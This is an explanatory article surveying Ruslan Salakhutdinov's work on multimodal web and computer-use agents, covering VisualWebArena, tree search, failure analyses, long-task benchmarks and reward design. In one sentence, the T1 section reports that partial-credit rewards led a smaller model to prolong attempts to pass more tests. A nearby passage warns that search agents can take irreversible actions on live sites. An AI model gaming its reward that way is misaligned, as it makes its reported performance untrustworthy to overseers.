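# Ruslan Salakhutdinov on what AI agents still cannot do

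## Salakhutdinov's talks and the agents they describe

Ruslan Salakhutdinov is a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who builds and tests AI agents. He uses "agent" to mean an AI system that takes actions to complete a task for a person, whereas a chatbot only replies. Most of his talks since 2024 concern web agents, which use websites by clicking, typing and reading pages. Computer-use agents do the same with any program on a computer. In talks and interviews between 2023 and 2026, he has said that these systems misread pages, fail to recover from wrong steps, struggle with tasks that take hours, and make too many mistakes to work unsupervised. He has usually proposed remedies too, often from his own research group.

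Salakhutdinov told Jacobsen in *Shaping the Future*, an interview for International Policy Digest, that he came to AI as an undergraduate in North Carolina in the late 1990s, through a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. He finished his doctorate under Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto in 2009, when Hinton was promoting what became known as deep learning. In the laboratory he sat beside Ilya Sutskever, later a co-founder of OpenAI. After two years at MIT, he taught at Toronto and then moved to Carnegie Mellon. He was Apple's director of AI research from 2016 to 2020. The Vector Institute's 2025 speaker biography, *Ruslan Salakhutdinov*, lists him as both a professor at Carnegie Mellon and vice president of research for generative AI at Meta. By May 2026 he was back at Carnegie Mellon and starting a company.

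Salakhutdinov co-authored Koh, Lo and colleagues' *VisualWebArena* (2024), a set of web tasks for testing agents, and co-developed the search method he recommends for agents that take a wrong turn. He and his students have worked through agents' failed attempts, so he has seen closely how they fail. His descriptions of failures are easier to take at face value than his ranking of the remedies, because he often recommends methods from his own papers and, for part of this period, held a senior post at a company that trains AI models.

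### From robots to websites

In 2023 Salakhutdinov spoke about robots, or at least simulated ones. He gave the talk *Building Embodied Autonomous Agents* (2023) at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR, but only its title survives. *Building Embodied Autonomous Agents with Multimodal Interaction*, a talk he gave at the Fields Institute in Toronto, has an abstract. The talk is undated, but the attached biography describes his chairing of the 2024 ICML conference as a future event, so 2023 is a fair guess.

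An embodied agent has a body, physical or simulated, and has to find its way around. The first half of the Fields talk dealt with agents that explore an indoor space and build a 3D semantic map, which records what the objects are as well as where they are. Salakhutdinov described a loop in which the agent explores training environments, uses what it gathers to improve its own object recognition without human labels, and then uses the better recognition to reach a named object. The second half covered how to get a language model trained only on text to accept images mixed in with the words.

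That second half leads to the later work, because a web page also mixes images and words. By the autumn of 2024 the web had become the main subject of his talks, even when he spoke to roboticists. On 25 October 2024 he gave a talk called "Multimodal AI Agents" in the University of Pennsylvania's robotics seminar, *Fall 2024 GRASP on Robotics* (2024). Two weeks later, on 8 November, he gave a talk with the same title at Harvard's Kempner Institute. The abstract of Salakhutdinov's *Multimodal AI Agents* (2024) covers agents that act on websites, a search algorithm that lets them explore before they commit, and VisualWebArena. It still expresses the old ambition, describing agents that "perceive, plan, and act autonomously" and closing with a promise about physical environments.

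Websites are more practical than buildings for this kind of research. Koh and colleagues host copies of whole sites on their own machines, so every agent works with the same pages. Web agents could also take over tedious work. Kannekanti (2025), in *Multimodal Autonomous AI Agents*, recalls that Salakhutdinov opened a later lecture by describing the hours people spend on dull clicking, searching and form-filling.

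The Jacobsen interview is the first item in which he speaks at length in his own words. It dates from about January 2025, judging by its references to new announcements from the CES trade show and to GPT-5 as unreleased. He explains the change from chatbots such as ChatGPT, which only answer questions, to agents that try to carry out the tasks people give them, such as booking a flight. The interview is good evidence of his opinions, but it is an unreliable source for figures because the text reads like lightly edited speech and some details are imprecise (he refers to a "Gemini 2.4").

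Salakhutdinov's most detailed account of web agents is a lecture in the spring 2025 course on advanced language-model agents at the University of California, Berkeley. It was the sixth of twelve lectures, and its most likely date is 10 March 2025. *Lecture 07* (2025), a set of course notes, dates the next lecture to Monday 17 March. *Lecture Note 6* (2023), written by someone who followed Salakhutdinov's lecture, is dated 11 March, with a year that must be a typo. The recording runs an hour and 17 minutes, and *Multimodal autonomous agents* is a sparse, machine-generated guide to its captions.

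Much of the detail about the talks comes from attendees' notes. They closely match *Benchmarks and Tree Search for Multimodal LLM Web Agents*, a set of slides on the same research by Daniel Fried, Salakhutdinov's Carnegie Mellon colleague and co-author. Both even include a sample question about the prices of the products in the first row of a page. According to the fullest notes, *Multimodal autonomous ai agents*, the lecture began with VisualWebArena, moved on to search and then the mass production of training tasks, and ended with a robot arm and attacks on agents. These notes list 950 tasks for VisualWebArena, while the paper lists 910. The notes are therefore a fair guide to what Salakhutdinov talked about, but the papers are more reliable for numbers.

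The abstract of Salakhutdinov's *Multimodal AI Agents* (2025), a talk for a summit at the University of California, San Diego, repeats the Kempner programme and adds the automatic creation of practice tasks on 150,000 live websites. On 19 July 2025 he had a 25-minute slot at an ICML workshop on computer-use agents for *Scaling up Multimodal AI Agents*. Only the title of that talk is available, but it fits the year's shift from measuring agents towards training them on a large scale.

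The last item is a long interview with the podcast DataFramed, dated 4 May 2026, and is the main source for his current views. The transcript is machine-generated, so individual words may be wrong. The "key takeaways" published with the interview are in the host's words, so they can't be quoted as Salakhutdinov's.

### One request, step by step

The agents in these talks all work in roughly the same way. In one sample task from Koh and colleagues, for example, the agent has to find the cheapest red Toyota priced between $3,000 and $6,000 on a classified-ads site with 65,955 listings. The agent consists of a multimodal model, which takes in images as well as text, and a small program that shows pages to the model and carries out its commands.

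The program first gives the model the request and an observation, which contains the address of the current page, the open tabs and the contents of the active tab. The model replies with one command from a list of twelve. It can click on something, hover over it, type into it, press keys, scroll, move between tabs and pages, or stop. If the search box is element 7 on the page, the model issues a command to type "Toyota" into element 7 and then one to press Enter. The program carries these out, the site returns a page of results, and that page is the next observation. The model might then sort the results by price, scroll to the first advertisement in the price range whose photograph shows a red car, and open it. Then it issues the stop command, with an answer attached if the request was a question.

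Koh and colleagues deliberately made 46 of their 910 tasks impossible. An agent succeeds on these only by stopping and explaining why the task can't be done.

In Kannekanti's account of the Berkeley lecture, the agent chooses each command by first making a plan, then working out what kind of page it is looking at, and finally picking an action. Before acting, it also needs visual grounding, which means linking words in the instruction to the right object or place in an image or on a screen. For example, it has to match "the red one" to element 31. Koh and colleagues gave general-purpose models written instructions with three worked examples, and trained no model for these steps.

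The paper formally describes the loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential decisions made with incomplete information. It has four parts, (S, A, Ω, T). S is the set of states the site can be in, A the set of actions, and Ω the set of observations. The transition function, T: S × A → S, gives the next state for each state and action. At step t, the site is in state s_t, and the agent receives an observation o_t and chooses an action a_t. The site then moves to state s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t).

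The task is partially observable because the state includes every listing on the site, but the agent sees only one page at a time. Finding the cheapest red Toyota means comparing all of them, so the agent has to keep track of the lowest price it has seen as it moves between pages. In the formal definition, the action depends on the current observation. A model given only that observation would lose the first page of results when it reached the second, so a practical agent needs some record of its earlier steps.

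T is also deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result. That holds for a copy on the researchers' own server, but it can fail on the live web, where another buyer may take the car between two clicks.

The last component is the reward, R: S × A → {0, 1}. When the agent stops, an automatic check gives 1 if the agent has reached the goal and 0 otherwise. For a task of buying the least expensive red blanket in a shop, the check opens the latest order and looks for the right product number and the word "Red". An agent's success rate is the share of tasks on which it earns a 1. There is no partial credit, so an agent that picks the second-cheapest Toyota after fifteen sensible steps scores the same as one that never left the home page. Koh and colleagues chose this knowingly and left graded scores to later work. Binary scores make agents easy to compare but don't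 show where an attempt went wrong.

### Four ways to show a page to a model

Much of the first part of the Berkeley lecture dealt with the choice of what the model receives as an "observation." A browser can supply a page in several forms, and the red Toyota looks different in each.

The most literal form is the HTML, the source code from which the browser draws the page. It is complete, and it suits a language model because it is text. But the code of one page can fill more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), according to *Multimodal autonomous ai agents*. Site owners often compress it until it is barely legible, and it conveys little about the page's layout. It may not contain the colour of the car if the seller showed that only in the photograph.

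The accessibility tree is a shorter text that browsers produce for assistive software such as screen readers. It lists the headings, links, buttons and fields without most of the code around them, and an agent can click an entry by giving its number. Pictures appear only through their text descriptions, and many have no useful description. Koh and colleagues tried to fix this by running a captioning model over every image and adding the captions to the tree, but the agent can then identify the Toyota as red only if the caption mentions its color.

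With a screenshot, the model can see that the car is red and in the second row. The difficulty is now indicating where to click. The obvious way is to give screen coordinates, but many models in early 2024 had not been trained to point that precisely.

Koh and colleagues therefore adapted Set-of-Marks prompting, a 2023 technique in which Microsoft researchers used image-segmentation software to divide a picture into regions and label each one. Their version uses a short script instead, because the elements of a web page don't have to be guessed from an image. The script finds everything a user can click or type into, draws a box around each item and prints a number on the box. The model receives the marked screenshot and a text list of the marks, and answers with a command such as "click 31".

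Koh and colleagues directly tested how much the numbered boxes help. GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading model of the time, attempted all 910 tasks twice with screenshots and captions, once with the accessibility tree added and once with the boxes instead. It succeeded on 15.05% of tasks with the tree and 16.37% with the boxes, a difference of twelve tasks. On a copy of the forum site Reddit, where small images sit close together, the rate rose from 12.38% to 17.14%, but on the shopping site it slipped from 19.74% to 19.31%. Google's Gemini-Pro did slightly worse overall with the boxes, which the researchers explain by citing an earlier finding that only GPT-4V could make proper use of such marks.

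Numbered boxes helped one model modestly, and they got around a weakness in pointing that later training could remove. *Lecture Note 6* had already raised the question in 2025 of whether newer models needed them. Salakhutdinov also treated the question as open. His list of needed improvements at Berkeley included finding the right level for an agent to interact with a website, whether through its HTML, a screenshot, or an API, which lets other programs use the site without a page.

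## Seeing web pages and recovering from wrong steps

VisualWebArena measures how much an agent gains from seeing a page. Its 910 tasks are spread over the classified-ads site, the shop and the copy of Reddit, and each depends on something visible, such as the colour of a shirt or the contents of a photograph. About a quarter of them include a picture from the user. In one, the agent has to add "something like what the man is wearing" to a wish list. An automatic check then opens the wish list and asks an image-reading model whether the saved product is a polo shirt and whether it is green.

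The first results, from early 2024, were poor. GPT-4, working from text alone, completed 7.25% of the tasks. Adding captions for the images raised that to 12.75%. GPT-4V did only a little better, completing 15.05% with screenshots and 16.37% when the screenshots had numbered boxes. Koh and colleagues gave 230 of the tasks to seven college students, who completed 88.7%.

More than half of the improvement over plain text came from the captions, so the text-only agent often lacked basic facts about the pictures. But captions leave out detail. One task included a photograph of a skyline and asked the agent to find that city's forum. The captioning model produced "city skyline with many tall buildings", which didn't identify the city. GPT-4V read the UPMC and PNC logos on the buildings, identified Pittsburgh and found the forum.

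Even with the images, GPT-4V failed about five tasks in six. It succeeded on only 30.1% of the tasks that the annotators had rated easy both to see and to carry out. It did slightly worse on tasks that involved reading text inside images (13.4% success, against 16.9% on the rest) and slightly better on tasks that required finding an exact copy of an image. No single visual skill explains why it did worse than the students.

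The students made mistakes too. Some gave up on finding a particular post after five to ten minutes, and others missed the cheapest product because they didn't check every page. A program that keeps searching and checks every page should do better than people at this kind of work, so 88.7% isn't an upper limit.

### How the agents failed

In the Berkeley lecture, Salakhutdinov divided the common failures into two groups, according to *Multimodal autonomous ai agents*. The visual failures were clicking the wrong item, not finding a specific item on a crowded page, and misreading positions, such as which products are in the first row. The planning failures were looping between pages, undoing finished work, and stopping too early. The appendix to the VisualWebArena paper has examples from both groups but doesn't count the failures, so it can't show which were most common.

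In one example that involves both groups, the task was to add the red product in the second row to the shopping cart. The GPT-4V agents clicked on a blue tablecloth in the first row, looked for an option to order it in red, and gave up when they found none. No agent that Koh and colleagues tested completed the task. Clicking the blue tablecloth was a visual error, but the agents could have fixed it by going back to the previous page.

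The other planning failures look similar. An agent comparing two makeup palettes spent most of its time switching between their tabs. Another, asked to add a country code to a phone number, typed the corrected number after the old one instead of replacing it, and repeated this until it ran out of steps. A third put a poster on a wish list, opened the list, saw no mention of waves in the text and removed the poster. A fourth, asked to order green chocolate bars, found the right product but stopped because the "add to cart" button was slightly below the visible part of the page.

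The design of these agents probably made loops and undone work more likely, because their instructions included the current page but no history beyond the previous action. On the wish-list page, the agent had no record of why it had chosen the poster. Koh and colleagues expected better tracking of past states to reduce the loops, and later results support this.

### Why small errors matter

Salakhutdinov argues that agents should take each step carefully because errors compound. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and it can't repair any of them, it completes a task of n steps with probability pⁿ. At 95% accuracy per step, it has about a 36% chance of completing a 20-step task. A table in Fried's slides gives 60% for ten steps and 21% for 30. Raising the accuracy to 99% lifts the 30-step figure to 74%.

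The agent's success rate depends heavily on whether it can repair its mistakes. If it noticed and corrected half of them without using extra steps, its effective error rate would fall from 5% to 2.5%, and its success rate over 20 steps would rise from 36% to 60%. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, examines the same argument for language models in general and describes how a strict checker, such as the proof checker Lean, can reject an invalid step so that the system can go back or try again. A shopping site has no such checker, so a web agent needs another way to detect its mistakes.

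The formula pⁿ also exaggerates how quickly success declines as tasks get longer, so it predicts benchmark scores poorly. GPT-4V with numbered boxes completed 25.8% of the tasks that a person could do in three actions or fewer, and 10.5% of those that required ten or more. If every step carried the same independent risk of failure, the first figure would imply a success rate of about 1% for tasks of ten actions. But tasks differ in difficulty, and an agent that can handle a site's first page can usually handle the next few as well. Compounding still helps explain why long tasks are harder.

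### Tree search, step by step

Salakhutdinov's remedy is to let an agent try several actions and return to an earlier page when they don't work out. Salakhutdinov's *Keynote* (2024) at a NeurIPS workshop has the same title as the paper behind this idea. In that paper, Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, add a search procedure to an existing agent without retraining its model. It works as follows:

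1. **Propose.** The model produces 20 suggestions for the next action, and the program keeps the five most frequent.
2. **Execute.** The program carries out each of the five actions on the site and adds the resulting states to a queue.
3. **Score.** The program takes the most promising state from the queue, and a second model call estimates how close it is to completing the task.
4. **Expand.** Unless the score is high enough to stop, the model proposes new actions from that state, up to five actions deep.
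5. **Backtrack.** The program returns to the next-best state in the queue and continues from there.

The search ends when a score passes a set threshold or when the program has examined 20 states. The agent then goes to the best state it has found. To save time, the program gives each new state the score of the state before it until it examines that new state.

The scores come from GPT-4o, which receives the request, screenshots of the pages so far, the earlier actions and the current web address. It classifies the state as a success (worth 1), as unfinished but on track (0.5), or as a failure (0). Single answers are noisy, so the program collects 20 and averages them. If six answers were "success", ten "on track" and four "failure", the state would score (6 × 1 + 10 × 0.5 + 4 × 0) / 20 = 0.55. The program would explore it before a state that scored 0.45.

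In one task, the agent had to put two kinds of canned fruit from the same brand on a comparison list. Without search, GPT-4o added the first, returned to the home page and never found the second. With search, it abandoned several low-scoring branches, typed in a query for the second product and completed the list.

Search raised GPT-4o's success rate from 18.9% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena. On WebArena, an older set of 812 tasks that don't require seeing images, the rate rose from 15.0% to 19.2%. The gain on VisualWebArena was largest for tasks of four to nine actions, where success rose from 12.7% to 22.2%. Koh and colleagues limited these agents to five actions, so the agents couldn't complete many of the longest tasks.

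They also tested variations of the method on a subset of 200 VisualWebArena tasks. The agent completed 24.5% of these without search and 37.0% with it. Success rose to 43.5% when the benchmark's own answer check replaced GPT-4o as the scorer. A scorer that always recognised a finished task would help, but the agent would still fail more than half the time because it often didn't propose the right actions within the limits. The 43.5% isn't quite an upper bound on what better scoring could achieve, since the answer check doesn't count states that are on track but unfinished.

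A simpler method achieved part of the same gain. The agent made several complete attempts, and the GPT-4o scorer picked the best. Performance levelled off at about 30% after seven attempts. Tree search limited to five states used about as much computation as five complete attempts and reached 32.0%. The larger advantage came from raising the limit to 20 states, which used more computation.

### What search costs

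A budget of 20 states can require up to 20 times as many model calls as an agent makes without search. Backtracking is also slow. A browser's back button may lose typed text or the scroll position, so the program resets the whole site and repeats every action that led to the chosen state.

That reset is possible on a researcher's copy of a shop, but not on a real one. If the agent places an order while exploring, it can't return to the state before the order. Search adds to this danger because the agent carries out actions before evaluating them. Koh and colleagues suggest blocking destructive actions with a classifier or site-specific rules, but they didn't test either safeguard. Their results therefore show what search can do when every mistake is reversible, a much easier setting than the live web.

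Other methods had also done better on WebArena without tree search. SteP, which the paper includes in its comparison, uses guidance for particular websites and scored 33.5%. AgentOccam, which changes the model's input, scored 43.1%, and a version with a judge scored 45.7%. GPT-4o with search scored 19.2%. On the 2024 evidence, giving the agent better information raised scores more than letting it explore. Koh and colleagues argue, plausibly, that the methods could work together, but they left the combination to later work.

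### How agents perform in 2026

In *PANDO*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.2 on all 910 VisualWebArena tasks with several kinds of input. The table shows their results beside the 2024 figures. For input with numbered boxes, it uses the best of their three versions.

| Input to the model | GPT-4 and GPT-4V, 2024 (Koh and colleagues) | GPT-5.2, 2026 (Li and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 7.25% | 11.4% |
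| Text and image captions | 12.75% | 24.8% |
| Screenshot, captions and numbered boxes | 16.37% | 38.4% |

The text-only score hardly changed in two years, while the score with boxes more than doubled. Newer models are much better at using images, and a better language model can't make up for a missing image.

Li and colleagues' own system, PANDO, reached 58.3%, still about 30 points below the students. It combines GPT-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.6 and saves routines, such as sorting products by price, to reuse in later tasks. Its success rate rose from 50.5% on the first 100 tasks to 61.0% on the last 310. VisualWebArena has about three tasks for each template, so part of that improvement may come from handling similar requests repeatedly, and an agent that visits a site only once would gain less.

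Progress on WebArena was faster. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, reports that success rates rose from roughly 14% to 61.7% in about eighteen months. It attributes the gain to designs with separate parts for planning, acting and remembering. A table in *OpAgent* (2026) lists an agent called GBOX AI at 68.0%, 10 points below the 78% that people achieve. Some of these systems had help, though. The OpAgent system, for example, uses tips that people wrote for each WebArena site, so its score there is weak evidence of how well it would handle an unfamiliar site.

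Later evaluations often use WebArena-Verified. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) explains that this version keeps the original setting but has audited tasks and more consistent automatic checks. According to the *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), an open model called NorthCUA-Pro outperforms the larger Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-Max on both WebArena-Verified and OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the desktop benchmark OSWorld. Desktop agents usually have to give screen coordinates without the help of numbered boxes. On the original OSWorld, Li and colleagues report that one family of agents improved from 20.6% to 72.6%. Models have clearly become much better at pointing, and NorthCUA's developers train for this skill directly with screenshots and target locations.

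*WebArena-Pro*, published by Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues in November 2026, is the most recent test. It has 300 tasks on 20 web applications that resemble services such as Slack, Notion and Spotify, and 79 of the tasks require audio or video. GPT 6.1 Sol in OpenAI's Codex and Claude Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code each completed 62.3% of the tasks, and Kimi 3.1 Pro in OpenCode completed 60.7%. These scores aren't directly comparable with those on WebArena, because the researchers discarded candidate tasks that a model solved on its first attempt.

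The software around the model made a large difference. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 29.3% of the tasks in a simple observe-and-act loop, but 48.0% in OpenCode. A low score can therefore be due to the software as well as the model.

### Which failures remain

Agents still have trouble with visual grounding. Li and colleagues examined 50 of PANDO's failures and attributed more than a third to grounding errors, the largest group. On WebArena-Pro, agents tried to use outdated references to page elements or clicked on buttons that something else covered. *WebFovea* (2026) is about similar failures on live websites, where the model chooses correctly but the click goes wrong. Video adds further difficulties. When asked to count how often a rapper appeared holding a Sprite, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 11, but the correct number was nine.

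Loops are now less common in the better systems, although a stronger model didn't remove them by itself. With screenshots and boxes, GPT-5.2 ended 39.5% of its VisualWebArena tasks by repeating actions that changed nothing. PANDO reduced this to 9.1%. Much of the improvement came from simple rules that respond to repeated actions. On a 300-task subset, these rules alone cut repetition from 39.1% to 23.8% and raised success from 38.6% to 44.2%. This is close to what the VisualWebArena paper predicted about keeping track of past states.

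Agents also still stop too early. Asked to publish a Notion page called "my summer vacation", Claude Opus 5.5 decided that the page didn't exist and stopped. The other four coding agents found and published it. In a related failure, GPT 6.1 Sol created six files on its own machine but didn't put them all in the online folder where the user wanted them. Kimi 3.1 Pro prepared a sales order but ran out of steps before saving it. Kerboua and colleagues found that 59% of the coding agents' failed attempts met at least some of the requirements.

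Neither of these failure analyses has a category for agents undoing finished work, which was prominent in Salakhutdinov's list. The problem may have become rare, but neither group set out to measure it.

### Search after 2024

The leading VisualWebArena systems no longer use tree search while they work. Li and colleagues list the original tree-search method at 26.4% and a later one, ExACT, at 33.7%. SGV, which uses a second model pass to verify an attempt, reached 54.0%. WALT, which builds tools for each website in advance, has a reported score of 52.9%, but it scored 45.2% when Li and colleagues reran it. PANDO makes one attempt and checks its progress along the way. These systems show that agents can recover from many mistakes without exploring a tree of alternatives, but the comparison doesn't prove that search stopped helping, because the newer systems also use stronger models.

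A simpler form of search is still possible on desktop tasks. Agent S3, which scored 72.6% on OSWorld, makes ten complete attempts and selects the best. This costs about ten times as much as a single attempt, and it is practical only if the first nine attempts leave behind no changes that matter.

NorthCUA's developers also use search in training. When an agent can't solve a practice task, they save the state of the software at points where they have verified the agent's progress, then explore different ways to finish from there. The successful attempts become training examples, including some in which the agent makes a mistake and corrects it. Fried's slides had listed using search to improve the agent itself as future work. Searching in practice software avoids the main danger of searching on a live site, because a mistaken order in a practice shop has no real consequences and the developers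 can restore the saved state.

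## Tasks that take hours and how to train agents for them

In the DataFramed interview of May 2026, Salakhutdinov said that agents succeed on about 45 to 50% of hard tasks lasting two to three hours. He was probably referring to *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that his group had released in April. This is an inference from the similar success rate, as the best agent tested completed 44.5% of all 200 long web tasks in the benchmark. The same agent completed only 11.0% of the 109 tasks that the researchers classed as hard.

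### What Odysseys measures

To base the tasks on real browsing, Jang and colleagues recruited 248 people in the US and UK to label stretches of their own Chrome history as tasks, and kept 696 of the 2,380 they labeled. Most of these were short errands on one site, so GPT-5.4 combined related ones into 90 longer tasks. It produced another 80 by expanding single errands, for example by turning a price check at one bagel shop into a comparison of several shops. The researchers wrote the remaining 30 based on their own needs. The tasks therefore cover realistic subjects, but a language model wrote 170 of the 200.

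In one of these tasks, the agent has to find exactly ten New York surgeons whose profile pages mention knee-ligament repair or similar procedures. It must enter them in a spreadsheet, leave all ten pages open, and note which hospitals appear most often. GPT-5.4 completed this in 93 steps.

Each task has a rubric of three to twelve requirements, and there are 1,225 requirements across all tasks. Another model reviews the agent's actions and screenshots and marks each requirement separately as met or not met. An agent completes a task only if it meets every requirement, but the researchers also report the average share of requirements met. For Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent, that share was 68.9%.

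The "two to three hours" is probably a rough estimate of how long a person would need. GPT-5.4 generated the 80 enlarged tasks under instructions to make them "plausibly multi-hour". Opus 4.6 took about 30 minutes and $2.50 to run 100 steps.

| Model | Easy (45 tasks) | Medium (46) | Hard (109) | All 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.8% | 71.7% | 11.0% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.0% | 58.7% | 3.7% | 33.5% |
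| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 50.0% | 1.8% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 31.1% | 17.4% | 4.6% | 13.5% |

Opus most often failed by researching for too long. In six of its 12 zero-credit runs, it collected information until it ran out of steps and never produced the document the user wanted. In four of its seven zero-credit runs, GPT-5.4 wrote a long, correct plan, then stopped after a few steps. Both models stalled on tasks with many parallel parts. One such task was to plan a trip to all 30 Major League Baseball stadiums, with a game, transport and lodging for each. Both got stuck collecting the schedules, the first stage, and scored zero.

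### How much the step limit mattered

Jang and colleagues stopped every run after 100 steps, and Opus reached that limit on 39% of the tasks. The limit allowed only about three steps per stadium for the baseball trip, which alone could explain much of that failure.

When the researchers doubled the step limit, Opus's success rate rose steadily, reaching 50.5% at 120 steps, 67.0% at 180 and 76.5% at the new limit. On 76 hard tasks, it rose from about 10% to 64.5%, so the low score on those tasks was mostly a result of stopping the agent early. For the strongest model, this longer run contradicts the paper's conclusion that performance levels off as agents get more steps.

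Extra steps didn't help every model. Qwen3.5-9B had solved one of the 76 hard tasks by step 100 and solved no more by step 200, because it kept switching between tabs without making progress.

A higher step limit would not have prevented all of Opus's failures. Jang and colleagues calculate that the success rate would have been 86.0% even if every run that reached 200 steps had eventually succeeded. On one task, planning a birthday weekend in New York, Opus spent 140 steps comparing hotel rates across every weekend in May and never wrote the plan. On another, it opened seven or eight pages about clinical trials, then switched to writing a program to fetch them. The program failed, the document stayed empty, and Opus met none of the seven requirements.

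Salakhutdinov's figure thus describes what an early-2026 model could do in about half an hour. When allowed twice as many steps, the same model could finish about three-quarters of the tasks, and Anthropic has since released stronger models.

### Why long web tasks are hard to train for

Salakhutdinov attributes this to how the models learn. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to high rewards. This works well for code and mathematics, which have verifiable rewards because a program can run the unit tests or compare the answer with a known one. But no program can check whether an agent has drawn up a good shortlist of surgeons.

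Long tasks add the problem of credit assignment, or working out which steps helped and which did harm. When a task takes hours, a pass-or-fail score like VisualWebArena's does little to identify those steps.

A simplified version of an Odysseys task shows how a rubric helps. The agent has to (1) find a recipe for Brussels sprouts, (2) check whether a pot comes in light green, (3) find a video about installing a dishwasher, and (4) leave all three pages open. Suppose it makes two attempts of 50 steps each. In the first attempt, it does everything correctly until step 48, when it closes the recipe page. In the second, it never finds a recipe and does nothing else.

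With a pass-or-fail reward, both attempts score 0. Many training methods compare each attempt's score with the average, which is also 0 here, so the model learns nothing from either attempt. If the reward is instead the fraction of the four rubric items an attempt meets, the scores are 0.75 and 0, and the average is 0.375. The actions in the first attempt then get a credit of +0.375 and those in the second get −0.375, so the model learns to prefer the first.

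This solves only part of the problem, because all 50 steps of the first attempt receive the same +0.375, including the mistake at step 48. The failed item narrows the search to actions that affected the tabs, but finding the exact step requires either checks during the attempt or many more attempts to compare. The model can gradually learn not to close the page if otherwise identical attempts that leave it open score 1.

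A rubric is also only as good as its judge. Jang and colleagues had people mark the rubric items for 120 of Opus's runs and compared the results with the model's judgments using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The rubric judge and the human markers agreed on whether the agent had met every requirement in 92.6% of tasks. The kappa was 0.849, which implies that chance agreement was about 51%. A judge that gave one verdict on the whole run agreed with the markers on 75.2% of tasks, with a kappa of 0.508, and missed about 30% of the successful runs. The comparison somewhat favours the rubric judge because the markers used the same list of requirements, but missing that many successes would still be a serious flaw in a training signal.

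### Practice tasks from the live web

Agents need tasks to practise on as well as rubrics to score them. Salakhutdinov told Jacobsen in January 2025 that developers already train models on all the available internet data and that "there's no second or third Internet". He expected model-generated data to help, but didn't think it could replace real data.

His group combined the two by using real websites and invented tasks. In *InSTA* (2025), the 150,000-website project he describes in his talks, a language model looks at each site and writes a task for it. Agents then attempt the tasks, and another model judges the attempts, so the researchers can train on the successful ones without needing people to write tasks or demonstrate solutions.

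The judge was right only 82.6% of the time, but the data was still good enough to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model to a success rate of 56.9%. That was higher than the rate of the 235-billion-parameter model that had collected the data, and 94.7% as high as Gemini 2.5 Flash's. A student model can outperform its teacher this way because it learns mostly from the teacher's successes.

*WebGym* (Bai, Taymanov and colleagues, 2026) combined about 146,000 of these tasks with tasks from nine other collections and broke some of the harder ones into easier parts, for a total of nearly 300,000. Training on this set raised an eight-billion-parameter model's score from 26.2% to 42.9% on websites it had never seen. GPT-5 scored 29.8% on a sample of the same test.

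Bai and colleagues wrote rubrics for their tasks, but used them only to make the judge more accurate. An attempt earned a reward only if it met every requirement. They did add a simple form of credit assignment by discarding any step that left the screen unchanged, even in a successful attempt. The model then learned from fewer attempts.

These collections cover many sites, but their tasks are short. The hard tasks in WebGym took 11.9 steps on average, while Opus averaged 81.3 steps on Odysseys even with the limit. Practising on thousands of unfamiliar sites should help an agent with each part of a long task, but gives it little practice in keeping track of a goal for hours.

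### More computation and a division of work

The rest of Salakhutdinov's proposal concerns how models are used after training. He told Jacobsen that they give better answers when they use more computation on a problem. Tree search is one way to do this, but the 200-step run suggests that letting a capable agent continue can also work. However, at the same speed, 200 steps take Opus about an hour.

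In the 2026 interview, he also described a large model directing smaller ones. This would suit the baseball trip, where a separate agent could research each stadium with its own step limit. Jang and colleagues also suggest using subagents for such tasks. Subagents would help less when each step depends on the one before. For example, an agent can't book a hotel until it knows the date of the game.

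Better record-keeping may provide some of the same benefit without a team of models. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) adds software that tracks the state of a task while Claude Code, a program for running AI agents, does the work. With the same model, Qwen 3.7-Plus, the added software raised the pass rate on WeaveBench, a test of long computer-use tasks, from 51.8% to 80.7%. That is a larger gain than Bai and colleagues achieved through training, although on a different benchmark.

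### Evidence on his diagnosis

Salakhutdinov's account makes two predictions: partial credit should improve training, and agents should be better at long tasks in fields with automatic checks.

In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) provide evidence for the first. They trained an agent that works by typing commands in a terminal instead of clicking. Each practice task came with a set of automatic tests, and the reward was r = P/20, where P is the number of tests passed. An agent that passed ten tests and failed ten on a hard task therefore received 0.5. The agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a separate set of 89 tasks, rose from 49.4% to 64.0%.

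The reward still arrived only at the end, so Yang and colleagues used a second network, called a critic, to help distribute credit among the actions. The critic predicts the final reward from an unfinished attempt. Each action's credit is the actual reward minus the prediction made at that point. If the critic predicted 0.3 and the attempt finished with 0.5, the next action's credit would be +0.2.

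An earlier run with pass-or-fail rewards had reached only 47.2%, but the results aren't directly comparable because that run used different tasks, a weaker starting model and an untrained critic. Partial credit can also lead agents to prolong their attempts in order to pass more tests, as happened in experiments with a smaller model. Because the tests were automatic, the results don't show whether scores from a model judge would work as well on the web.

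The second prediction has mixed support. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from PANDO's, tested 17 models on 46 tasks with automatic checks and partial credit. The best model, Grok 4.5, completed 28.3% of the tasks, even though a pass required only 95% of the available credit. Automatic checks therefore don't make every long task manageable. But 79% of the unsuccessful runs ended at a 90-minute time limit with the agent still working, so this test has a weakness similar to that of Odysseys. The agent from *T1* also improved less on this test, with its average score rising 4.3 points to 27.9.

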